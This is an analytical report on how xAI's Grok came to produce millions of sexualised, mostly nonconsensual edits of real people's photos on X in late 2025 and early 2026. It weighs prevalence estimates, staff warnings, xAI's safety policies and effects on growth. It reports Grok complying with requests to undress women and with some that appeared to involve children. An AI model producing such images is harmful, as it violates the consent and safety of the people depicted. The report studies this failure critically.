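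## How did Grok come to undress real people on X, and how often?

Ani is a fictional character, so conversations with it mainly put the user at risk, but Grok's image tools could alter photographs of real people, usually without their consent. Between August 2024 and December 2025, xAI removed most of the obstacles to turning a stranger's photo into a sexualised picture and publishing it.

### How the obstacles fell

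xAI launched Grok's image generator in August 2024 without most of the safeguards that had become standard in the industry, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. Users soon filled X with bizarre and offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities. The barrier that fell here was the usual reluctance to depict real people. Ordinary people were still fairly safe, because the tool worked from written descriptions, and a model can draw a face from a name only if it has seen many pictures of that person. xAI also limited the generator to paying subscribers of X.

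The photo editor of March 2025 let users target anyone else, since they now needed only one picture of a classmate, for example. In May, cases surfaced of people using Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. The image worker whom Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed estimated from memory that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of such requests, which is consistent with these cases. Even if the real rate was half that, Grok was undressing people routinely, and xAI could hardly have blamed a rare malfunction.

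In June 2025, a post about Grok editing photos of real women passed 27 million views. No tool changed that month, but many people learned from the post what Grok would do, and anyone at xAI who did not already know could have learned it too. Musk later blamed "adversarial hacking", which fits poorly with what most users were doing. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, Grok complied with simple and direct requests, so these users did not need to circumvent anything.

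xAI began allowing nudity in August 2025, when it released its Imagine tool with Spicy mode built in. Accounts differ on how much nudity the mode allowed. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, says it permitted partial adult nudity, while xAI's rules banned pornography using real people's likenesses. Musk put the American limit at "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". AI Forensics describes full nudity. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported at the launch that users could also generally depict real people and celebrities in Imagine, with some apparent extra restrictions. The same tool could therefore depict real people and make nudes, and xAI was relying on its rules and filters to prevent nudes of real people.

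Most of the pictures that caused the outcry in January came from Grok's own account on X, not from spicy mode. The account answered people's requests in public and generally made much tamer images than Imagine did. Spicy mode still got much of the blame, and Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, named it when he condemned the images that month. The mode is good evidence that xAI was willing to offer sexual pictures.

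In December 2025 xAI merged its editing tools into X. Musk announced on 29 December that users could edit any image on the network with one click, according to Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site. Anyone with an account could now do this without paying or having to save a picture and upload it elsewhere. People had already been asking Grok's account for such edits for months, and AI Forensics found that the requests escalated throughout December.

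Conger and colleagues date the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

The button and Musk's posts came only two days apart, so it is difficult to say how much of the increase each caused. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures imply a total of about 4.62 million images from 29 December to 8 January. If that total is comparable with the Times's, Grok posted between 130,000 and 220,000 images over 29 and 30 December, a daily rate well over double that of the week before. Use was therefore probably rising before Musk shared his bikini picture, but most of the growth came afterwards, when news coverage and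 imitation were also drawing people in.

Musk knew early on what people were doing with the tool. On 2 January a user remarked that their feed looked like a bar packed with women in bikinis, and Musk's reply included a laughing emoji, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). He also laughed that day at bikini edits of famous people, including himself, so he may have thought it was all a harmless joke.

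### Good intent and age words

xAI publishes some of Grok's standing instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent*", an Ars Technica article written during the surge, found that xAI had last updated the safety section about two months earlier. In rules that it ranked above all its other instructions, xAI forbade Grok to help with requests that clearly aimed at creating or distributing CSAM. It also directed Grok to "assume good intent" and to avoid "worst-case assumptions without evidence", and added that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean that somebody was under age.

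Instructions like these are reasonable in some ways. Adults often call each other girls, and some teenagers are 18 or 19. A chatbot that treated every request containing either word as abusive would refuse to help with a school play or a birthday card, and Musk had long complained about refusals of that sort. xAI also banned CSAM outright in the same rules.

But the rules suit written requests much better than photographs. If a user uploads a picture of a real person, the picture is usually better evidence of that person's age than the word the user chooses to describe them. And a woman whose clothes Grok removes has not agreed to it, however good the user's intentions are. Assuming good intent doesn't resolve the more important doubts, which are about the age and consent of the person in the photo.

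Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab helps firms put safeguards on AI products, told Belanger that a chatbot had no practical way to apply the requirement of "clear intent." He recommended using systems separate from the generator to check both the request and the finished image, because a harmless request can produce a bad picture if the generator's training data link ordinary phrases to young-looking or scantily dressed people. Georges sells this kind of protection and admitted that he was making assumptions about xAI's internal systems, but checking the finished image would catch failures that a rule about intent would miss.

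It is uncertain how much these instructions contributed to the surge, because Grok's behaviour also depended on its training, including the labelling of AI-made nudes, and on whatever filters xAI had in place. The instructions do show that xAI had told Grok to go ahead in doubtful cases. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded after an investigation that xAI and X had launched the image tool without proper safeguards.

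### Why it mattered that Grok replied on X

Apps that digitally undress women had existed for years, but Reuters notes that they were mostly confined to niche websites and Telegram channels and usually took some effort or money to use. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the older process as four steps: an abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a picture of the target, generate the fake in private, and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply did all of this, because the target had often posted the photo already, the user only had to tag Grok underneath it, and Grok's answer was a public post.

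Grok's account posted the pictures it made publicly, so even a person who only wanted to see whether it would work ended up publishing the result where the target and the target's followers could see it. With an ordinary undressing app, that person could have kept the picture private.

People mostly used Grok's account under other people's posts. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics report, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of mention, including requests to check a fact. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. (AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 as requests for images, which is a mistake.)

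Targets also tended to find out at once. An article in Lawfare pointed out that X notified them of each new picture, whereas a person whose photo goes through a private app may never know. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on New Year's Eve of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and she assumed it would refuse. Nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. She told Reuters that when she protested there, many copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones.

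David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok "is just completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works". He was referring to how fast and widely sexual images could spread once anyone with an X account could make them. Grok also differed from its big rivals in what it would make. ChatGPT refused to put real people into sexualised clothing when Bloomberg tested it in January, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report. It refused even though OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for erotica at the time.

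*Grok'd*, an analysis by the British non-profit Centre for Information Resilience, observes that ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale". The word "visibly" matters because people use those tools mainly in private, so nobody outside the companies can count what they produce. Those tools do refuse some requests, but part of the contrast with Grok arises because researchers could watch Grok's account.

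Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The Star reports that the other top five websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. Grok produced about 85 times as many as the five sites combined if 79 is their total, or about 17 times as many if 79 is the average for each site. The comparison leaves out images that people made in undressing apps and kept private.

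Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, Grok would have needed less than four hours to make as many sexualised images. Many of Grok's images showed someone in a bikini, however, so they were not necessarily as harmful as the forum's sexual videos.

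### What each count measured

All the counts below cover what Grok did in public on X. They leave out what people made privately in the Grok app and on its website, where AI Forensics found "vastly more explicit" images and videos.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65 per cent, or about 3 million; 0.5 per cent, or about 23,000, appeared to show children |
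| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 20,000 images | 53 per cent; no overall total |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour |
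| Reuters | 10 minutes, 2 January | Requests to put people in bikinis | Public posts | 102 requests; 21 fully met, 7 partly |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images that Grok met | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | About 3 per cent |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and estimated from this that Grok had posted 3,002,712 in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Over 11 days, that is about 273,000 a day, or 190 a minute.

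With a sample of this size, the 95 per cent margin for sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, or about 30,000 images. Classification errors could matter more. The Center used an AI classifier with an F1 score of 95 per cent, Red Hot Cyber reports. F1 falls when a classifier flags innocent pictures or misses sexualised ones, so a high score means it made few mistakes of either kind. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the total is slightly too high or too low.

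The Center's definition of a sexualised image probably matters most in interpreting its figure of 3 million. It counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid intended to look sexual. That would include an image made by someone who asked Grok to put them on a beach in an ordinary swimsuit, so the figure is not a count of women undressed against their will. The Center did not say how many of the images were made without consent, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

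The New York Times estimated the number of sexual images of women at about 200,000 a day, a figure it called conservative. It used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand.

Much of the gap between the Center's 65 per cent and the Times's 41 per cent arises because the Times left out men and children. Bouchaud found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same share held for the Center's sexualised images, about 53 per cent of all the images Grok posted would have been sexualised images of women. The remaining 12 percentage points probably reflect the Times's stricter test of what was sexual. The Times also covered two fewer days, but Grok posted relatively few images on those days.

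Bouchaud's own figure of 53 per cent is based on clothing, whatever the pose or purpose, and covers an earlier week, so it is not directly comparable with the other results, although it looks close to them. He used an AI model to classify the images and checked 100 by hand. The report gives no daily breakdown, so it is unclear whether half of Grok's pictures were already of this kind before Musk's posts or whether most of the sample came from the last two days.

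### Why 6,700 an hour is less than 3 million in 11 days

Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour comes to about 161,000 a day, well below the Center's 273,000. This is odd, because she was watching in the middle of the surge, when one would expect an above-average number. She did not obviously use a stricter definition, since she calculated that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, a higher share than the Center's.

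The most likely reason Oh's estimate differs from the Center's is that she saw fewer of Grok's posts. If 85 per cent of the images she collected were sexualised, her figure of 6,700 an hour implies about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, or 189,000 a day. The Times's total averages about 489,000 a day. Unless 5 January was unusually quiet, Oh probably missed more than half of what Grok posted. In that case, her estimate is too low and doesn't really conflict with the Center's.

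The detection company Copyleaks found an even lower number, roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. This figure is low for a similar reason, since it covered only the images that the company had observed, and Copyleaks called it conservative. The "well over 6,000" an hour that Canada's privacy commissioner mentioned in June 2026 is not a separate count. He attributed it to researchers, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026), and it looks very much like Oh's figure.

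Reuters' review is the smallest of the January studies, but it counted requests as well as results. Grok fully or partly met 28 of the 102 requests, or 27 per cent, far below the 90 per cent that the xAI worker remembered. The worker was giving an impression of requests seen over several months inside the company. Reuters looked at ten minutes of public posts, most of which disappeared within 90 minutes, and said that Grok had complied in "at least" 21 cases, so its 27 per cent is a minimum. Neither figure reliably shows how often Grok refused during the surge, but both are far too high for a product whose owner banned pornographic images of real people.

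The 102 requests Reuters counted in ten minutes were a small part of the traffic, since Grok was posting an average of about 3,400 images every ten minutes that week. Multiplying that count would therefore not give a reliable daily total.

### How firm is the figure for children?

The Center based its estimate of 23,338 images that appeared to show children on 101 such images in its sample. Over the eleven days, that is an average of one image about every 41 seconds. Since Grok made far fewer images on the first two days, the real rate was probably lower then and higher in early January.

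Each of the 101 images represents about 231 in the total, so chance affects this estimate much more than the estimate of 3 million. A 95 per cent range runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, but it doesn't account for mistakes about age, which is hard to judge from a picture, particularly an artificial one. Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center checked these images by hand. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

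In Bouchaud's report, an AI model judged that 2 per cent of his images showed people aged 18 or under, but that figure is not comparable to the Center's because it includes fully dressed children and 18-year-old adults. He examined those images himself and found 30 showing girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 per cent of his sample. The Center's share was more than three times as high. The periods and definitions differ, and both numbers are small, so I would not put much weight on the exact total. Even at Bouchaud's lower share, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of these.

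### How many of the images were nonconsensual?

Fontana and colleagues came closest to measuring nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). They sampled Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X had restricted the tool. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had apparently made it. A human reviewer checked all of them and confirmed 1,526.

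More than two-fifths of the model's positives were therefore wrong, so counts that rely on AI with only spot checks by people may be unreliable. The January counts may be more accurate, because recognising a bikini is easier than deciding whether a picture shows a real person whom somebody else has sexualised. The human judgements were also imperfect. Three reviewers who labelled the same 200 conversations agreed substantially but not completely, and only one person reviewed the full set.

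In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The other 1,469 (96 per cent) concerned somebody else, and most were presumably made without that person's consent. A large share of the January images were therefore probably nonconsensual too, but the 96 per cent cannot be applied directly to the Center's 3 million, which includes images that would not have met the stricter definition.

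AI Forensics' before-and-after comparison is better evidence of how well X's restrictions worked. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. The fall from 65 per cent to 3 per cent does not measure the restrictions' effect, because the two figures come from studies that counted different things.

About 81 per cent of the targets that Fontana and colleagues identified appeared to be women. Their model classed 23 per cent of targets as private individuals, but that figure is weak because human checks found that the model assigned the right public role only 52 per cent of the time. Bouchaud found that only 6 per cent of Grok's images showed recognisable public figures, which suggests that most of the people depicted were ordinary users and minor influencers, at least in December.

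The 1,526 later cases of abuse came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts produced a fifth of the cases. X could have prevented that fifth by suspending the nine accounts, unless their owners had opened new ones.

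## What did staff warn of, and how did management respond?

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and that such images might be illegal. The Post reported that the company ignored such warnings. That is plausible, but the reporters quote neither the messages nor any manager's reply.

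### When did the warnings start, and who heard them?

The Post does not date the warnings either, so it is unclear how long management had to act before xAI merged its photo editor into X. A warning in the spring of 2025, soon after xAI released the editor, would have given management more than six months, while one in mid-December would have left only days.

*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report by Gold from early January 2026, cites a November article in The Information, a technology news site, which reported that staff at X worried Grok's image generator "could lead to the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful images". The Information's article predates the scandal, so the worry was not hindsight. Management could also have read about it in the press before the December launch, even if no internal message reached them.

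Gold also spoke to someone with knowledge of X who said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content from Grok, both internally and to Musk. Of the main press accounts, only this one reports that a warning reached Musk. It relies on one unnamed person, and "inappropriate content" could cover Grok's political posts as well as its images, so it doesn't establish that anyone told Musk specifically about Grok undressing people in images.

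The number of separate witnesses is unclear. Gold's report appeared about four weeks before the Post's, so its sources were not repeating the Post, but the same people could have talked to both outlets, and to The Information before that. Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, quotes two more former xAI employees for The Verge. The Post's earlier story may have influenced them, but they also described things it had not, such as how xAI decided what to release. One of them left in early 2026, so they were still at the company when the flood of images began.

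### Why X's usual check misses a new image

Part of the staff's concern was technical. Social networks usually find child abuse imagery by hash matching. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded picture, and the network compares it with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations keep for images already confirmed as illegal. Nobody at the network has to look at the pictures or keep copies of them.

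A simple version would shrink a picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares, then write 1 for every square lighter than the average and 0 for every darker one. A photo of a dog on a beach becomes a string of 64 digits. Nearly all the digits stay the same in a smaller copy of the photo, so the program reports a match. A photo of a birthday cake would differ from the dog in about half of the digits, as two random strings would, so the program reports no match. Real systems are more elaborate but work on the same principle.

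Hash matching is good at stopping people from sharing the same illegal files for years. But it can detect only images that are already on a list, because it doesn't analyse what a picture shows. An image that Grok has just generated isn't on a list, and neither is the photo the user started from, which is typically an ordinary picture of a clothed person. X could add the new image's code only after someone had found it and confirmed that it was illegal, and by then other users might have seen it.

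Catching a new image takes a classifier, a filter that judges what a picture shows, such as nudity or a child. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can certainly scan images for children and make the AI more cautious if it finds any. He added that scanning slows the tool down, uses more computing power and sometimes leads it to reject harmless requests. Those drawbacks matter to a company trying to win users from ChatGPT, but OpenAI accepted them too.

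It is not clear which classifiers xAI was running. Gold's source on xAI doubted that the company still used outside tools from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and Hive, a content moderation firm, and thought that relying on Grok for the checks could be riskier. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, though X or xAI may have got Thorn's technology through a third party. Hive did not reply. One of Field's sources said that basic filters for CSAM remained in place in early 2026, so xAI probably had some automatic check, though its quality is unknown.

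### Who was responsible for Grok's pictures?

xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams, Siddiqui and colleagues report. The difference is only partly relevant to images that undress people, because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A team ten times the size with the same job might not have spent much time on such images.

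The staff responsible for handling illegal images worked at X and had little or no oversight of what Grok posted there, according to Gold's sources at both companies. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Musk had merged the two companies in March 2025, so this was partly a failure of ordinary management. Some warnings may never have reached anyone who could act on them, so it may be inaccurate to say that management ignored them all.

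Meanwhile, X was laying off engineers who might have built a better check. The Information's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*, citing two people with direct knowledge of the cuts, reported that in October 2025 X laid off half of the engineering team that built and ran its systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. The team had more than 100 members before Musk bought Twitter and fewer than 20 before these layoffs, which implies that fewer than ten remained. X was cutting these engineers because Musk wanted Grok, the product its safety staff were worried about, to take over as much of X's engineering as possible.

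Gold names the three senior employees who announced in December that they were leaving xAI. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, Norman Mu led the post-training and reasoning safety team, and Alex Chen led the training of Grok's personality and behaviour. They announced this around the time of a meeting at which Musk, according to Gold's source at xAI, "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video tool, Imagine. Gold does not report why they left. Whatever their reasons, it was bad timing for xAI to put its image editor in front of everyone on X in the same month that it lost them.

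One of Field's sources said that xAI had let its safety team go and that this was partly why Grok turned towards sexual content. His account doesn't fit easily with the fact that three people publicly announced their own departures, though he may have meant other colleagues. If he meant cuts in the winter, they also came too late to explain the companions and Spicy mode, which xAI released in the summer.

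After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more safety staff and a manager to deal with law enforcement. Siddiqui and colleagues report that it advertised for someone to develop models that would "detect and remediate violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety". This roughly describes the classifiers that hash matching cannot replace. The advertisement suggests that xAI thought it had too few people doing such work, not that it had none. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February. Field found that the organisation chart Musk shared that month did not mention a safety team. Field's source said that "safety is a dead org at xAI", but xAI may instead have put its new recruits in the product teams.

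Devin Kim, who worked on Grok's post-training, is the only former employee to make such complaints under his own name, and his are mostly about other matters. He sued xAI in June 2026, days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, according to TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026). He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The warnings that The American Bazaar lists from his complaint concern discriminatory behaviour and information about weapons of mass destruction, so his allegations do not show that he warned anyone about undressing. If they are true, they show how xAI treated one persistent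 critic, which would help explain why others might have kept quiet.

### Warnings from outside the company

In August 2025, ten days after xAI released Imagine, fifteen American consumer, privacy and child-safety groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate it. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), is the clearest warning on record because anyone can check its date and wording.

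When the groups tested the tool on 11 August, they found that xAI did not offer the Spicy option for real photos that users uploaded. Users could still apply it to pictures Grok had generated, some of which could look like specific real people. A journalist at The Verge had already reported that Imagine made topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The groups also complained that the age check in the app came with the birth year 2000 already selected, so a child only had to accept it.

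The groups' main prediction was about uploaded photos. They wrote that lifting the limit on these was a small choice xAI could make at any moment, and that it "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Large numbers of such deepfakes appeared less than five months later. The groups were right about the danger of combining real photos with a permissive tool, but they had focused on the wrong part of Grok. Most of the pictures came from Grok's account on X, which was already editing real women's photos when the groups wrote their letter.

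On 5 January, Winters (2026) wrote to the authorities again for the Consumer Federation in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*. He contrasted the obstacles to using real photos in August with what xAI now allowed on X, and called the result one of "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company". The August letter is good evidence that the result was foreseeable, but Winters had no inside information about the decision and inferred from what xAI released that the choices were purposeful. The groups had addressed the August letter to the authorities rather than to xAI, so we can't be sure that anyone in charge of Grok read it.

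xAI did respond to one outside complaint. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told the company in late 2025 that its reports of suspected child exploitation lacked details that the police needed. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, described what followed in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The company arranged a meeting, rebuilt its reporting tools and, by 10 January, had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. It now includes names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them.

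This is xAI's own account to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, so it will present the company favourably, but it includes figures that the centre could contradict. Fernández also wrote that xAI had filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026. The daily rate had roughly tripled, though the resubmitted reports may account for some of the increase. He did not separate images made by Grok from material uploaded by users. Even so, the volume of reports in 2025 means that when xAI made image editing easier, it knew some of its users were looking for this material.

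### What did xAI's written rules cover?

On 20 August 2025, six days after the groups' letter, xAI (2025) updated its Risk Management Framework, a public document on how it handles dangers from its models. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control but never mentions sexual imagery. It concentrates on requests that could foreseeably lead to more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. To be released, a Grok model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure.

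This is less damning than it sounds, since other AI companies' frameworks of this type are also mainly about catastrophes. But it had consequences for staff. xAI promised that employees could anonymously report breaches of the framework, with protection from retaliation. An employee worried about weapons information could use that channel. One worried about undressing would have had trouble finding anything in the framework that xAI was breaching. (If Kim's allegations are true, the promise was not worth much even on weapons, because xAI fired him within weeks of publishing it.)

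xAI also wrote in the framework that it monitored Grok's public conversations on X, "observing and rapidly responding" to risks of the kind the framework covers. It even counted Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because the public could scrutinise what it did. That makes it hard to believe that nobody at xAI noticed the undressing requests, which users were making in public from May onwards.

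xAI's rules on sexual images were in its acceptable use policy, which bans "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation or exploitation of children, Gold reports. The policy restricts what customers may do and gives xAI grounds to suspend an account, but it does not oblige the company to test a tool before releasing it. People could also disagree about whether "pornographic" covers an image of a stranger in a bikini. In the version dated 14 August 2026, xAI states that it reports suspected CSAM to the national centre, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

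Neither document therefore set a rule for xAI itself on undressing people in images. The one governing xAI's releases left out sexual images, and the other covered them but was addressed to users. xAI may have had stricter internal rules that it did not publish.

xAI (2025) issued a revised framework on 31 December, the day that Musk shared his bikini picture, and xAI (2026) another on 30 June. The June version makes an assessment of serious risks a condition of any public release, which is a real improvement on paper. Its four main areas are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI reserves the right to consider other risks, but even after the scandal it did not add sexual images of real people to the list.

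### How did management weigh growth against the risk?

Some evidence suggests that xAI considered the risk. In August it did not allow Spicy mode to be used on uploaded photos, presumably to prevent nudes of real people. It is not known who chose that limit, or whether the same person had any say over Grok's account on X.

The most direct evidence on the other side is Musk's complaint about restrictions on Imagine, shortly before the surge. Gold's source does not specify which restrictions he disliked, and they may not have concerned sexual content. But staff who had just heard the owner complain about limits would have needed some courage to propose new ones. Field's other source said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," and added that to Musk safety meant censorship, in a sense.

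It is also unknown whether xAI formally reviewed the image editor before merging it into X. Field's sources make that sound unlikely. The man who left in early 2026 described little or no safety review apart from basic filters, and said the company made many of its release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said that engineers put their work straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed it. Neither was talking specifically about the December launch. If xAI did decide on the launch in that chat, there may be a written record of who argued for what, which would be far better evidence than anything now public.

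Management's first public answer put the responsibility on users. On 1 January an xAI employee told a user who had complained that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. Two days later, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X's safety account followed with a promise to remove illegal material and suspend accounts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X had neither apologised for what Grok could do nor announced a change to it. (Grok's account did post about "lapses in safeguards" on 2 January, but a chatbot's reply to a user is not evidence of what its makers had found.)

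This answer suggests that management may instead have heard the earlier warnings and concluded that punishing users afterwards would be enough. That would have been a poor judgement, since suspending an account does not help the person in a picture that is already circulating. New Mexico alleges that the company ignored warnings. The public evidence so far is consistent with that allegation, but also with management misjudging the risk or with warnings getting lost between X and xAI.

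### What SpaceX told investors

When SpaceX prepared to sell shares in 2026, it had to disclose allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content representing children. In the filing, which Reuters saw in April, the company also warned that inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

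In the version it published in May, SpaceX went further and told investors that Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes presented "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", as WIRED reported in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Musk had blamed hackers for Grok's failures in January, but SpaceX now attributed part of the risk to features that it had designed and was still selling. In its June amendment, SpaceX also stressed misuse by third parties and admitted that it might not be able to find or fix every problem with its AI before it arose.

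Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, because investors can sue over omissions. The disclosures show that by May 2026 the company had recognised the risk of these modes and decided to keep them. They came after the scandal, so they are not evidence of what management knew in 2025.

The potential legal costs looked bearable. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses across all its disputes, WIRED reported. Even if all of it had been for Grok's images, it would have been about a twelfth of the $6.3 billion that the company's AI division lost that year. In August 2026, SpaceX put its probable and reasonably estimable losses at $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That figure includes privacy and intellectual property disputes as well as those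 over Grok's deepfakes, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026).

SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had told investors too little about xAI's loss of staff. Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", and the group objected that SpaceX's IPO filing did not mention it, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

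## Did looser limits bring Grok more users?

Grok gained a lot of users in January 2026, while its sexualised pictures were spreading on X. The timing suggests that the pictures contributed. But Grok had already been growing for months, and by April downloads of its app had fallen by well over half.

### The January surge

Grok's app used to rank dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps on Apple's App Store. Musk resented this and accused the major players of colluding against Grok. In January the app entered the top ten. According to Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm cited by Siddiqui and colleagues, average daily downloads worldwide were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same days of December. Musk boasted that Grok was "hitting #1 on the App Store in one country after another".

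App store rankings mostly reflect recent downloads, so an app can climb quickly even if few people keep using it. The newsletter Big Technology, using estimates from the data firm Apptopia, reports that Grok's daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as news of the undressing broke. Use of Grok also rose, with its share of daily users among chatbot apps going from 12 per cent in December to 15.2 per cent in January, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

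X seemed to benefit too. Nikita Bier, its head of product, wrote on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the network's history, Conger and colleagues report. He did not mention the images. Grok was posting about 489,000 of them a day, or about 0.14% of the roughly 350 million daily posts that Social Media Today reports for X, though they could still have attracted many views and angry replies. The four days also included 3 January, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and people go to X for such news. Bier gave no breakdown of the engagement, so his claim is very weak evidence that the images were responsible.

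### Publicity, new features and the time of year

Fortune (2026) reports that traffic to ChatGPT's website recovered in January after two months of decline, and that Gemini's site passed 2 billion monthly visits for the first time. Some of the 72 per cent growth that Sensor Tower reported for Grok is therefore probably growth in the whole market. Market growth can't explain all of it, because Grok's share also rose from 12 to 15.2 per cent, which means that its daily users increased by about 27 per cent relative to the market.

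Any estimate of how many users the looser limits brought also has to subtract the growth Grok already had. On Apptopia's figures, Grok's share was 1.6 per cent in January 2025 and rose by an average of just under one percentage point a month over the rest of that year, then by more than three points in January 2026, which looks like a jump. AIGazine reports growth of 9.85 per cent in November, 13.78 per cent in December and 15.81 per cent in January, which looks more like an existing trend continuing. Apptopia's figures probably deserve more weight, because it is unclear whether AIGazine's percentages refer to users or visits.

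The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of the looser limits, because the looser limits caused the publicity. Some people presumably downloaded Grok to make undressed pictures of someone, and others because they had seen it in the news and were curious. People could make such pictures on X without the app, so curiosity may explain many of the downloads. X's own restrictions may have prolonged the rise by sending people to the app, which went on producing sexual content in private. They probably did not start it, because downloads seem to have surged before the restrictions began on 9 January.

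One-click photo editing was also a new feature with harmless uses. About a third of the images Grok posted during the surge were not sexualised, and an editor that refused to undress anybody would have attracted some of the same users.

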